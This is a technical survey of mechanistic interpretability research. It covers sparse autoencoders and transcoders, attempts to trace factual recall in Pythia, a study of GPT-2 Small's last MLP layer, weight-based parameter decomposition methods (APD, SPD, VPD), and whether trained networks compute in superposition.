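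The objects in their next example are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will still learn one latent for each combination, because then only one latent is active per object, while separate latents for colour and shape would require two. But when $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are active at once, separate latents need $2k$ active and combined latents need $k^2$. For $k = 3$ that is 6 against 9, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features. In both cases the SAE learns the features that need fewer active latents, regardless of what later layers read.

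The last example concerns functions that need several neurons. Chughtai and Bushnaq use ten ReLU neurons that approximate $x^2$, but three neurons are enough to show the problem. Two networks can have the same three neurons but different output weights.

| $x$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | output with weights 1, 2, 2 | output with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
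| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |

The first network gives the squares, and the second gives the sums 1, 1 + 2 and 1 + 2 + 3. Their activations are identical on every input, so any method that uses only activations must return the same answer for both. This proves the second premise only for such methods, because the output weights make it easy to tell which function each network computes.

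When many functions share the layer, we can no longer understand it at a glance. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 functions, each with 10 neurons, and writes the results into 10,000 dimensions. Each neuron then serves 20 functions on average. Each function's activity spans a ten-dimensional subspace, in which perhaps only one direction matters to later layers and the other nine are by-products. Latents fitted to the activations would roughly follow these subspaces, so they might look interpretable but still have very complicated interactions with the next layer.

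The fact that a feature looks interpretable is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives one reason in its title. Another is that the random layers of Hänni and colleagues make ANDs readable even though no later layer uses them.

### The replies to Chughtai and Bushnaq

Several readers replied that we can test a feature by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that this gives some evidence that the feature has a causal role. But a direction that is only close to one of the model's own features could pass the same test.

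Another reader argued that little is lost if an SAE finds "red square" where the model uses "red" and "square", since a person still learns which concepts are present. The authors answered that the same argument applies equally to the raw neurons. Neurons represent the activations with no reconstruction error, and every feature of the model is some linear combination of them. The reader replied that concepts are much harder to recognise in raw neurons than in SAE latents. That seems right, and it means that an SAE can be useful even if its latents don't match the features the model uses.

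Studying weights instead raises a different objection. A classifier's weights may show that it separates A from B, but whether it is safe depends on what A and B are, which we learn from data.

Chughtai and Bushnaq list transcoders among the methods that go in the right direction, because a transcoder uses both the input and the output of a layer. A commenter pointed out that transcoders can still pick up structure that belongs to the data. For example, if an MLP only rotates a plane and the data lie on a curve in that plane, a transcoder could learn one latent for each segment of the curve and use it to predict the rotated segment, even though the layer applies the same rotation to every segment. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and they doubt that the basic version of any public method handles all their examples.

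They also agreed that they have no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be". Their arguments support the claim that current methods miss the sparse feature description, but not the claim that none exists, since the phrase "features of the model" presupposes that there are features to find.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions that presupposition. The strong feature hypothesis is that features are linear directions with specific functions, and that any mechanism in a model can be usefully broken down into them. A single mechanism that can't usefully be broken down this way would count against the hypothesis, and factual recall may be one.

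### An attempt to read factual recall from the neurons

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They worked with 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They isolated the five consecutive MLP layers that do the recall, which have about 50,000 neurons in total. The input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and a linear reading of their output gives the sport. On a filtered set of athletes whose names are two tokens long, this reduced model was right 86% of the time.

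The task calls for ANDs. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but it doesn't follow that someone called Michael Duncan did.

The team's first hypothesis resembles the construction for U-AND. It proposes that each neuron responds to several athletes, for example by computing (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan). Such a neuron also fires for "Tim Jordan", but each athlete activates a different set of neurons, so the right facts add up and the errors average out. All three predictions of this hypothesis failed.

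- The five layers should work side by side, so cutting the connections between them should do little. The researchers replaced the signal on each connection with its average, and performance fell significantly, most of all for connections from the first of the five layers.
- The neurons that recognise a name should matter equally for every fact about that person. The team checked nine facts about Michael Jordan by disabling one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. Only two facts showed even a moderate correlation, and the answers to both were years.
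- The neurons that feed the output should compute the ANDs themselves. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the AND effect at the output came directly from the nonlinear step of such neurons.

The last test needs a measure of how far a quantity behaves like an AND. Let $E$ be its average value, $A$ mean that the first name is Michael, $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and a bar mean "not". The measure is

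$$E(A,B) - E(\bar A,B) - E(A,\bar B) + E(\bar A,\bar B).$$

The measure equals 1 for an AND, −1 for an OR, and 0 for anything that adds up contributions from the two names. The researchers applied it before and after each neuron's nonlinear step, which distinguishes neurons that compute an AND from neurons that amplify one computed earlier. They warn that the setup involved many subjective choices.

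These failures rule out recall in a single step, but they are consistent with computation in superposition over several layers, because a network that alternates between computing and cleaning up would also perform worse if someone cut the connections between its layers.

The second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer resemble each other, and the later layers look up the scrambled version. If the early layers only scrambled names, a linear classifier trained on their outputs should do no better than chance at naming the sport. Its accuracy started at about 50%, compared with 33% for chance, and rose fairly smoothly across layers, with a marked increase between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do.

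Some scrambling does occur. Most layers went 60% to 70% of the way towards destroying the additive structure of the names, compared with 20% to 40% for layers with shuffled weights. The data therefore fit a mixed account in which early layers scramble names and also begin to look them up. The team found this account extremely hard to falsify, which makes it less informative than it sounds.

One fairly interpretable neuron, in layer 5, fires more strongly for baseball players. Its activation is higher for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links".

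The team considered the ambitious version of the project to have mostly failed. The results are good evidence that the computation is spread over many neurons and several layers, but we can't tell from them whether a better set of features would make it readable. There were over 30 neurons for each athlete studied, so these facts alone would not force the network to share neurons. Other information in the same layers may well force it to, and the experiments covered only a small part of that information. The experiments also predate transcoders, which Nanda helped to introduce the following year.

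### Whether a lookup table has intermediate steps

In a later post of the series, the Google DeepMind team argue that the failure should not have been surprising. They define a pure memorisation task as one in which known examples help with new ones only by showing how common each answer is. They also distinguish microfeatures, such as "is Michael Jordan", which pick out one example or a few closely related ones, from macrofeatures, such as "first name is George", which cover many examples and could in principle support a general rule.

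In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature of the input helps to predict the answer, because if one did, it could be used to make better guesses about new examples. Any intermediate state that bears on the answer must therefore be an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for everyone else. We can accurately describe each neuron as a lookup table and the layer's output as a sum of lookup tables, but none of the intermediate values means anything, and the only complete account is the whole table written out.

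Much of this follows from the definitions, so its importance depends on how much of a model's work is pure memorisation. Even the sport task isn't quite pure, because the surname alone allows better guesses than chance, and the cultural origin of a name may be a further clue. The team call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are a clear example, because adding "s" usually works but speakers have to memorise exceptions such as "children". We could hope to understand how a network applies the rule, but perhaps not how it stores the exceptions.

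The argument also fails to rule out a sparse description. It excludes only a summary shorter than the table, and the table itself is extremely sparse because only one entry applies to each name. The table could even be faithful to the network's computation. A network built on Adler and Shavit's plan could give each name its own channel of neurons, and the entry "if Michael and Jordan, then basketball" would then describe a step that the network performs.

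Each neuron may instead be a weak classifier that adds an arbitrary amount to the score for every athlete, so that the right answer emerges only from the total. The Google DeepMind team mention this as a hypothesis worth exploring. If it is true, no group of neurons corresponds to any entry in the table, so the table gives the right outputs but misdescribes the steps. This would support the strong claim that no faithful sparse description exists. Their experiments don't show which of the two accounts is more accurate.

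The claim that a description is too long is better supported. If 1,500 facts are unrelated and each has three equally likely answers, any exact record of the answers needs about $1{,}500 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2{,}400$ bits on average, and no choice of features can reduce that. A person could still read a table of 1,500 names. A table of everything a language model has memorised would be far longer, though a computer could search it. The size of the dictionary needed to hold it would have to be calculated separately.

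The team also suggest asking why a network gives an answer instead of how it recalls the fact. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, so they can address the "why" question even if there are no readable steps inside the network.

### A layer with a legible part

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, describes a layer that seems to be partly legible, the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. Balogh names 27 of the 3,072 neurons in this layer (layer 11, counting from 0). Seven of them fire on most tokens, and each tracks a different sign of ordinary, predictable text. The other twenty form what Balogh calls an exception handler, for tokens where the next token is hard for the model to predict. Five of these push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", ten suppress wrong candidates, and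 five detect boundaries such as paragraph breaks. Balogh writes out the roles of the 27 neurons as a short program and labels the remaining neurons, about 3,040, "not individually legible".

The pattern appears to come from training. For pairs of neurons, Balogh divides the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one fires. The highest value among the first five exception neurons is 0.998, compared with 0.53 in a randomly initialised copy of the model. No other layer of the trained model exceeds 0.384.

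The program describes which neurons fire when, and Balogh says it is diagnostic rather than causal. One neuron reliably indicates that the exception handler is active, yet setting it to zero changes the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.1%. Setting all twenty exception neurons to zero raises perplexity by 2.1%, from 31.79 to 32.44. The five that push towards common words supply 54% of the size of the layer's output when the handler is active, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh gives no such figure for the other 3,040 neurons, so we can't tell how much of the layer's contribution to prediction the program leaves out.

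It is also unclear what the other neurons do. Balogh says they hold entangled knowledge, but the study's own test suggests that the layer retrieves few facts. Balogh added up these neurons' contributions, strongest first, for 160 factual prompts, and the right word reached the top ten at some point for 18 of them. The method found "second" after "300,000 km per", but it ranked "Paris" only 6,092nd for a prompt about the capital of France. Balogh concludes that the layer mainly strengthens or weakens predictions that attention has already supplied. If so, its illegible part is not the kind of lookup table the Google DeepMind team had in mind.

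This is a single-author preprint on one layer of a small, old model, and it uses only Wikipedia text. Its main result for the sceptic comes from examining neurons one at a time, and the compressed-copy view predicts the same result for shared neurons. Balogh acknowledges that SAEs might find further structure in the 3,040 neurons. The study is therefore compatible with all three claims about missing descriptions. Balogh's method does allow a sharper test, because it isolates the exact contribution of those neurons to the layer's output. One could train a transcoder on that contribution alone and check whether the transcoder's rules predict what happens when someone changes the neurons.

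## The view that the description should be made of pieces of the weights

Chughtai and Bushnaq's pair of three-neuron networks had identical activations on every input but computed different functions because their output weights differed. Bushnaq and several colleagues, first at Apollo Research and later at the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore describe a network by its weights, which Goodfire compares to source code. They think a layer that shares its neurons among many functions can have a sparse description even if no good list of activation directions exists. The description would consist of pieces of the weights, called mechanisms, that each do one job.

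### Why capacity points to the weights

One reason for this view is Bushnaq and Mendel's result that the number of parameters in a network, rather than the number of neurons, limits how many distinct operations it can perform. If every operation uses up some of the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for operations.

Their construction also suggests looking for terms that sum to the weights. When one large network does the work of many small ones, each of its weight matrices is essentially a sum with one term for each small network. On an input that concerns only $s$ of the small networks, the other terms contribute only interference, so deleting them changes little, and the list of terms is therefore a sparse description of the large network.

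This doesn't show that a trained network is such a sum. There are infinitely many ways to split a set of weights into a sum, so the view needs a rule for choosing one.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the first such rule, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They write all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and train $C$ vectors of the same length, $P_1, \dots, P_C$, called parameter components. A component can involve many neurons and several layers. For example, they contend that if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, a single vector of weights implements that knowledge, and deleting this vector should leave the output unchanged on inputs that don't require the fact.

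Training imposes three requirements, each with its own loss.

1. *The components sum to the original weights.* The loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$. Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness, but components can satisfy it without matching any step of the computation.
2. *Few components are needed on any one input.* APD first estimates how much each component matters for the output on input $x$. Switching components off in every combination would take too long, so it uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the weights change slightly. It then adds up the $k$ components with the highest scores to get weights $\kappa(x)$, runs the network with these alone, and penalises the difference in output:
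$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\, f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big).$$
3. *Each component is simple.* Simplicity here means low rank, where the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions to which it responds. Rank changes in jumps, which gradient descent can't follow, so APD penalises the singular values $\lambda$, the strengths with which a matrix acts along its main directions:
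$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,j} \lambda_{c,l,j}^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p < 1,$$
with $l$ running over the weight matrices and $j$ over the directions in each. With $p = 1/2$, strengths of 4 and 0 cost 2, while strengths of 2 and 2 cost 2.83, so the loss favours concentrating a component in few directions.

Without the first requirement, the components could form a different network with similar outputs, as a transcoder can. Without the third, the whole network could count as a single component.

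For example, the code $h = f_1 - f_2$ stores two features using the weights $(1, -1)$, which split naturally into the components $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. When only the first feature is on, the first component alone gives the right output. When both are on, both components are needed, and together they reproduce the network's mistake of reading both features as absent. The decomposition therefore keeps the interference that the compressed-copy view discards.

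### What stochastic parameter decomposition changes

APD has three practical problems. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the researcher has to guess $k$ in advance, and gradients are often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addresses all three with a method called SPD.

To save memory, SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents:

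$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{T}.$$

The vector $V_c$ determines which inputs the piece responds to, and $U_c$ determines what it adds to the result. A matrix of 3,072 by 768 weights has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840 numbers. The number of pieces can exceed the rank of the matrix, as superposition requires. Because every piece has rank one, SPD drops the simplicity loss. If a mechanism consists of several pieces, they have to be grouped afterwards.

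To replace gradients and the choice of $k$, SPD trains a small network to predict the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece. A value of 0 means that one can remove any amount of the piece without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that one can remove none of it. SPD tests these predictions by multiplying every piece by a random number

$$\mu_c = g_c(x) + (1 - g_c(x))\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Important pieces stay fully on, and unimportant ones come on by random amounts. The full loss is

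$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random, one layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p.$$

The first term again compares the sum of the pieces with the original weights. The second penalises changes in the output when random multipliers apply to every layer at once. The third does the same for one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes importances towards zero, since otherwise the predictor could assign high importance to every piece on every input.

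The random multipliers make it hard for a decomposition to include pieces that the network doesn't have. Suppose a mechanism passes a number through unchanged, and a false decomposition replaces it with two copies, each specialised for one kind of input, plus a third piece of the opposite sign so that the weights still add up. If only the important copy were switched on, the output would be correct. With random multipliers $r_2$ and $r_3$ on the other copy and the negative piece, the output is $1 + r_2 - r_3$ times what it should be, which is wrong on almost every trial. A transcoder is not tested this way, which is why Olah's transcoder could learn a special latent for one repeated input.

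### Results on networks with known answers

Both methods have been tested on the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, in which a network compresses features through a bottleneck. The correct decomposition has one piece for each feature's column of weights. The table gives the average similarity in direction between each true column and its best match, and the ratio of their lengths. Both would be 1 for a perfect match.

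| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an extra layer | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The extra layer copies the bottleneck unchanged. A transcoder could split this copying into ever narrower cases, but in the smaller network SPD used only two of the 20 available pieces for it, one per dimension.

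In a harder test, a network with only $d = 50$ neurons has to compute $m' = 100$ functions, $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. Researchers dispute whether this network computes in superposition. APD found a component for each function, but some components also computed part of a second function. SPD split the input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 pieces, one per function, whose connections to the neurons closely matched those in the original network. SPD also worked on a version with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three layers, where APD worked poorly.

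The two methods give different results for the output weights $W_{\text{out}}$. APD split them into roughly one component per function, whereas SPD found 50 pieces that are nearly always active together, so they amount to a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was an artefact of a badly chosen $k$. The geometry supports this view, because the neuron patterns of 100 functions must overlap in a 50-dimensional space, so a piece meant for one function would also respond to others. For one active input, SPD's description therefore consists of one piece of the input matrix and the entire output matrix, so it doesn't have a self-contained rule for each function.

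The test is also easier than a real MLP layer in that its 100 features enter through 1,000 dimensions, so the layer's inputs are not in superposition.

### A whole language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. It recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model trained to continue repeated sequences, and applied the method to part of GPT-2 Small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-layer language model, which appears to be the largest that this family of methods had decomposed as a whole by late 2026. The model has 3,072 MLP neurons per layer and 67 million parameters, of which the decomposition covers the 28 million outside the word embeddings.

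Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's random multipliers and adds a second set, optimised to damage the output as much as possible. Random trials alone had missed serious faults because the worst combinations of multipliers are rare. VPD also adds a penalty on pieces that matter on many inputs.

The description uses 9,972 pieces, which together hold between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the full list isn't much shorter than the original weights. But only about 205 pieces matter for an average token, and those hold less than 3% as many numbers as the weights.

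How well the pieces stand in for the model depends on which ones are left on.

| Pieces left on | Prediction loss | Share of training compute at which the model itself reached this loss |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| important pieces, others by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

A description limited to the important pieces therefore performs like the model did early in its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on all four MLP layers for comparison. VPD gave a lower loss than the transcoders for the same number of active units when each method used its standard training objective, but it no longer had a clear advantage when the objectives were matched.

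The clearest findings concern attention. An attention layer contains several parallel units called heads, and many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, a single pair of pieces produces much of that behaviour in several heads, and removing the pair's contribution destroys those heads' attention to recent tokens. Researchers who studied one head at a time would have divided this single mechanism among several heads.

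The decomposition uses fewer than 10,000 pieces, even counting those in attention, while the model has 12,288 MLP neurons. The main run allowed only 3,072 pieces for each MLP input matrix, one per neuron, but runs with up to four times the capacity used no more pieces. So the decomposition gives no direct evidence that the model has more mechanisms than neurons, though a piece can take part in more than one function.

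Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) demonstrate a related method on a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They tie each piece of the weights to the activation features it responds to or produces, because they think parameter decompositions would otherwise not be unique. Their method works at this scale partly because it gives up on using weights instead of activation features as the starting point.

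### Cost and settings

VPD uses far less memory than APD, which would need about 280 billion numbers to hold 10,000 components of this model's 28 million weights. But judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts which pieces matter now has about 540 million parameters, about 19 times as many as the weights it helps to explain.

This also makes the description harder to read. A transcoder latent has an encoder vector that determines when it fires. In VPD, the predictor determines when a piece counts as important, using information from all layers and the whole text, including later words. The defence is that the predictor is only a shortcut for ablation experiments, and that people can learn what a piece does from the examples on which it matters. In a test where a language model picked the odd one out among such examples, the pieces were about as coherent as ordinary transcoder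 latents, once the researchers discarded importances below 0.1.

The forum version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, although Sharkey worked on both papers. They call scaling parameter decomposition costly and risky, and propose decomposing only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component.

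VPD no longer requires a guess at $k$, but it still depends on its settings. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output badly. If it is too low, too many pieces matter at once. That penalty and two learning rates usually need the most tuning. The number of available pieces matters much less. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied it from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the transcoders' count grew roughly in proportion to their size.

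A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted the method's basic assumption because transformers don't seem very sparse. Two of the attention pieces matter on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so part of the paper's model clearly isn't sparse. A reply there was that the method should in theory separate two circuits that are both active on most tokens, but may not do so in practice.

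### How much damage should a faithful description survive?

The decomposition fails under long attacks. After 20 steps of searching for the most harmful way to switch unimportant pieces on and off, the average divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 11, so the damaged model was confidently predicting different tokens from the original.

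Some of this weakness is expected in a network that computes in superposition. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each add an error of 0.001 with a random sign. Together they typically add about 0.1, because most of the errors cancel. An attacker who removes only the pieces with negative errors leaves a total error of about 5, so even an exactly correct decomposition could fail the test.

VPD's evaluation makes the attacker use the same choice of pieces across a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit accidental noise on a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the changes that people would realistically make, and they describe a list that omits inactive pieces as mostly, but not completely, faithful. They also think their decomposition should be more robust than it is.

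### Whether "simple" is well defined

Rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity because several unrelated mechanisms can add up to one rank-one matrix. In one hand-built network, 64 circuits share layers 21 neurons wide, and groups of eight circuits start or end at the same neurons, so the eight matrices in a group sum to one rank-one matrix. Splitting that matrix wouldn't reduce the number of important pieces on any input, so the importance penalty gives no reason to split it. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in trained models, where some pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when their input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

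VPD addresses this with an extra penalty, which penalises one frequently used piece more than several rarely used ones. If a piece matters on $n$ tokens in a batch, its penalty is about $n\log_2(1+n)$. One piece that matters on 500 tokens has a penalty of about 4,480, while two that matter on 250 each have a total penalty of about 3,990, so training now favours the split.

This fixes one known failure but doesn't define simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues call the lack of a principled, general measure of simplicity an open problem. They also point out that a short description of the weights used on an input isn't the same as a short description of the computation. In an MLP layer, the difference is the nonlinear step.

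### Layers that memorise

A decomposition of the weights can leave out much of what the nonlinear step computes, as in the U-AND layer. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, the layer's input weights split into 1,000 rank-one pieces, each connecting one feature to about 500 neurons. The pieces sum exactly to the original weights, and when three features are on, only three pieces matter. This decomposition meets every requirement, but none of its pieces is an AND. The 499,500 ANDs arise only where two pieces reach the same neuron and the ReLU acts on their sum.

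The same could happen with factual recall. A decomposition might find one piece for "Michael" and another for "Jordan", while recalling Michael Jordan's sport depends on how the two combine at thousands of neurons. The output weights might contain pieces for individual facts, but if there are more facts than neurons, the patterns for different facts overlap, and the method may return the whole matrix as one block, as it did in the 50-neuron model.

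Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they haven't yet explained this step. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but one can't compute the model's output from the diagrams alone. They expect the interactions to be manageable because unrelated circuits that interacted strongly would disrupt each other's results, so training should keep those interactions weak. This is a good reason to expect little interaction between a fact about the Eiffel Tower and a rule for adding months, but it helps less with two names whose interaction is what the layer has learned.

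Their first measurements are mixed. They scored the interaction between each pair of pieces in an MLP's input weights by multiplying how much the two share neurons by how often they are active together. Most pairs scored low, and many of the high scores were within groups of related pieces or involved a few pieces that interact with almost everything. The second layer had especially many interactions, and they suspect this is because it was poorly decomposed. The score is crude and doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output.

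For facts that follow no rule, pieces of the weights can't give a shorter description than features, but they could be more useful if each fact had a piece that could be removed or rewritten. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this kind of edit on emoticons. They found a piece in an MLP's output weights that matters after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output so that the model predicted "o" next. The edit worked, but a conventional fine-tuning method with 947 training examples had fewer side effects. They had picked emoticons because a small number of pieces seemed to be devoted to them. Editing a single memorised fact would be a harder test, since the layer would have to store that fact separately from thousands of others that use the same neurons.

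## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The hand-built layers show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never find them. The networks that Adler and colleagues trained on logical formulas shared neurons across functions, but began to fail at about the point where functions outnumbered neurons. To show that training produces computation in superposition, researchers needed a small network that computes far more functions than it has neurons and whose workings they could check. A candidate from 2025 started a dispute that lasted more than a year.

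### The compressed computation model

The candidate is the 50-neuron network on which Braun and colleagues tested parameter decomposition. It has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, which are usually zero and otherwise take random values between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ spreads the inputs over 1,000 dimensions. A skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, is meant to supply the $x_i$ part, leaving the MLP to compute the 100 ReLUs.

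The obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Whenever an ignored feature is active, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \tfrac16,$$

so the average over all features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06. It seemed to have found a way to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, trace the gain to a flaw in the setup. (They first posted the analysis in June 2025, according to LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup*, a topic page on the forum where much of the dispute took place.) The skip connection doesn't deliver $x$. It delivers $W_E^T W_E\,x$, which differs slightly from $x$ because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03. The MLP has to make up the difference, so its real target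 is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^T W_E.$$

The matrix $M$ mixes a little of every input into every other input's output.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained an MLP directly on this target with different choices of $M$. With $M = 0$, its loss on sparse inputs never fell below 0.0833. With a random $M$ it did, and the improvement grew with the size of $M$'s entries until they reached about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its loss went straight back to 0.0833. This rules out the possibility that mixing only helped training find a good solution to the original task.

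The "probably" in their title is fair. The trained neurons read and write mostly in the 50 directions where the mixing is strongest, but weights the researchers built by hand from $M$ alone beat the naive loss without matching the trained network.

### Why squared error does not reward sharing

A short calculation explains most of this. Let column $i$ of a matrix $T$ be the network's 100 outputs when only feature $i$ is on, with value 1. The correct $T$ is the $100 \times 100$ identity matrix. Since every output passes through 50 neurons, $T$ has rank at most 50, so its total squared error is at least 50. The naive network has exactly this error, with 0 for each of the 50 features it computes and 1 for each of the 50 it ignores. A network that shares neurons between features therefore cannot have a lower total error than the naive one on inputs with one active feature.

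An arrangement that treats all features alike can at best tie. If each feature's own output is $t$ times the correct value, the limit on rank forces interference into the other 99 outputs, with squares that add up to at least $t^2$ on average. The squared error per feature is therefore at least

$$(1-t)^2 + t^2,$$

which is never below 1/2, the naive average. Inputs with several active features break the tie. A neuron that serves two features gives the wrong value when one is positive and the other negative, while a neuron with a single feature doesn't have this problem.

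With mixing, the correct table is $I + M$, and some directions carry more of the target than others. Fifty neurons can reproduce the 50 strongest directions and drop the 50 weakest, which carry less than half of the total. For the overlaps in Braun and colleagues' model, this gives a loss of roughly 0.065, close to the 0.06 that the network reached.

### The same task with a fourth-power loss

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the skip connection, so that the target was exactly $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and changed the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. One error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 100 errors of 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power. The new loss therefore penalizes ignoring a feature much more heavily relative to a little interference everywhere.

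The calculation above carries over. With perfectly even interference, the fourth-power error is $(1-t)^4 + t^4/99$, which is smallest at $t \approx 0.82$.

| Solution, with one feature on at value 1 | Error in its own output | Error in each other output | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive, average over features | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| evenly shared, $t = 0.82$ | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.006 |

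The shared solution is worse by one measure and about 90 times better by the other. The trained network behaves much like this idealised shared solution. It computes all 100 ReLUs about equally well, and its outputs are on average 0.81 of the correct value. The naive solution's fourth-power loss is 28 times that of the trained network. The gap is smaller than in the table, as expected when interference is uneven and two features are active on a typical input. Every loss exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, also produced sharing. With an exponent of exactly 2, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest.

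They then worked out how the network does it. The input weights fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and the other near −0.02. Each feature has large weights to 5 to 7 neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword activate, and the small negative weights keep the other neurons at zero. The output weights nearly equal a rescaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the linear map that comes closest to undoing them.

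The researchers tested whether a feature is identified by which neurons are active or by their exact activations. They took the activations that feature $i$ produces and placed them on the neurons of feature $j$'s codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was then $j$.

They also replaced all the weights with a description that has only three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. This gave 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The description still needs a list of codewords, but a designed list can work about as well as the trained network's own. A designed network reached 1.12 times the trained loss with codewords of five neurons, spread evenly over the layer and adjusted to overlap as little as possible. Without that adjustment, designed codes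 gave 1.67 to 1.90 times the trained loss.

This is the clearest case so far of training that produces computation in superposition. The network computes twice as many functions as it has neurons, and people can rebuild its mechanism. It resembles the random codes of Hänni and colleagues, though Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match only suggestive because those codes compute ANDs. The sizes of the large weights are only partly explained. They vary from neuron to neuron, and setting them all to the same value makes the network worse. Neurons that serve more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. The researchers also trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. Its errors were spread evenly, but they didn't check it for codewords.

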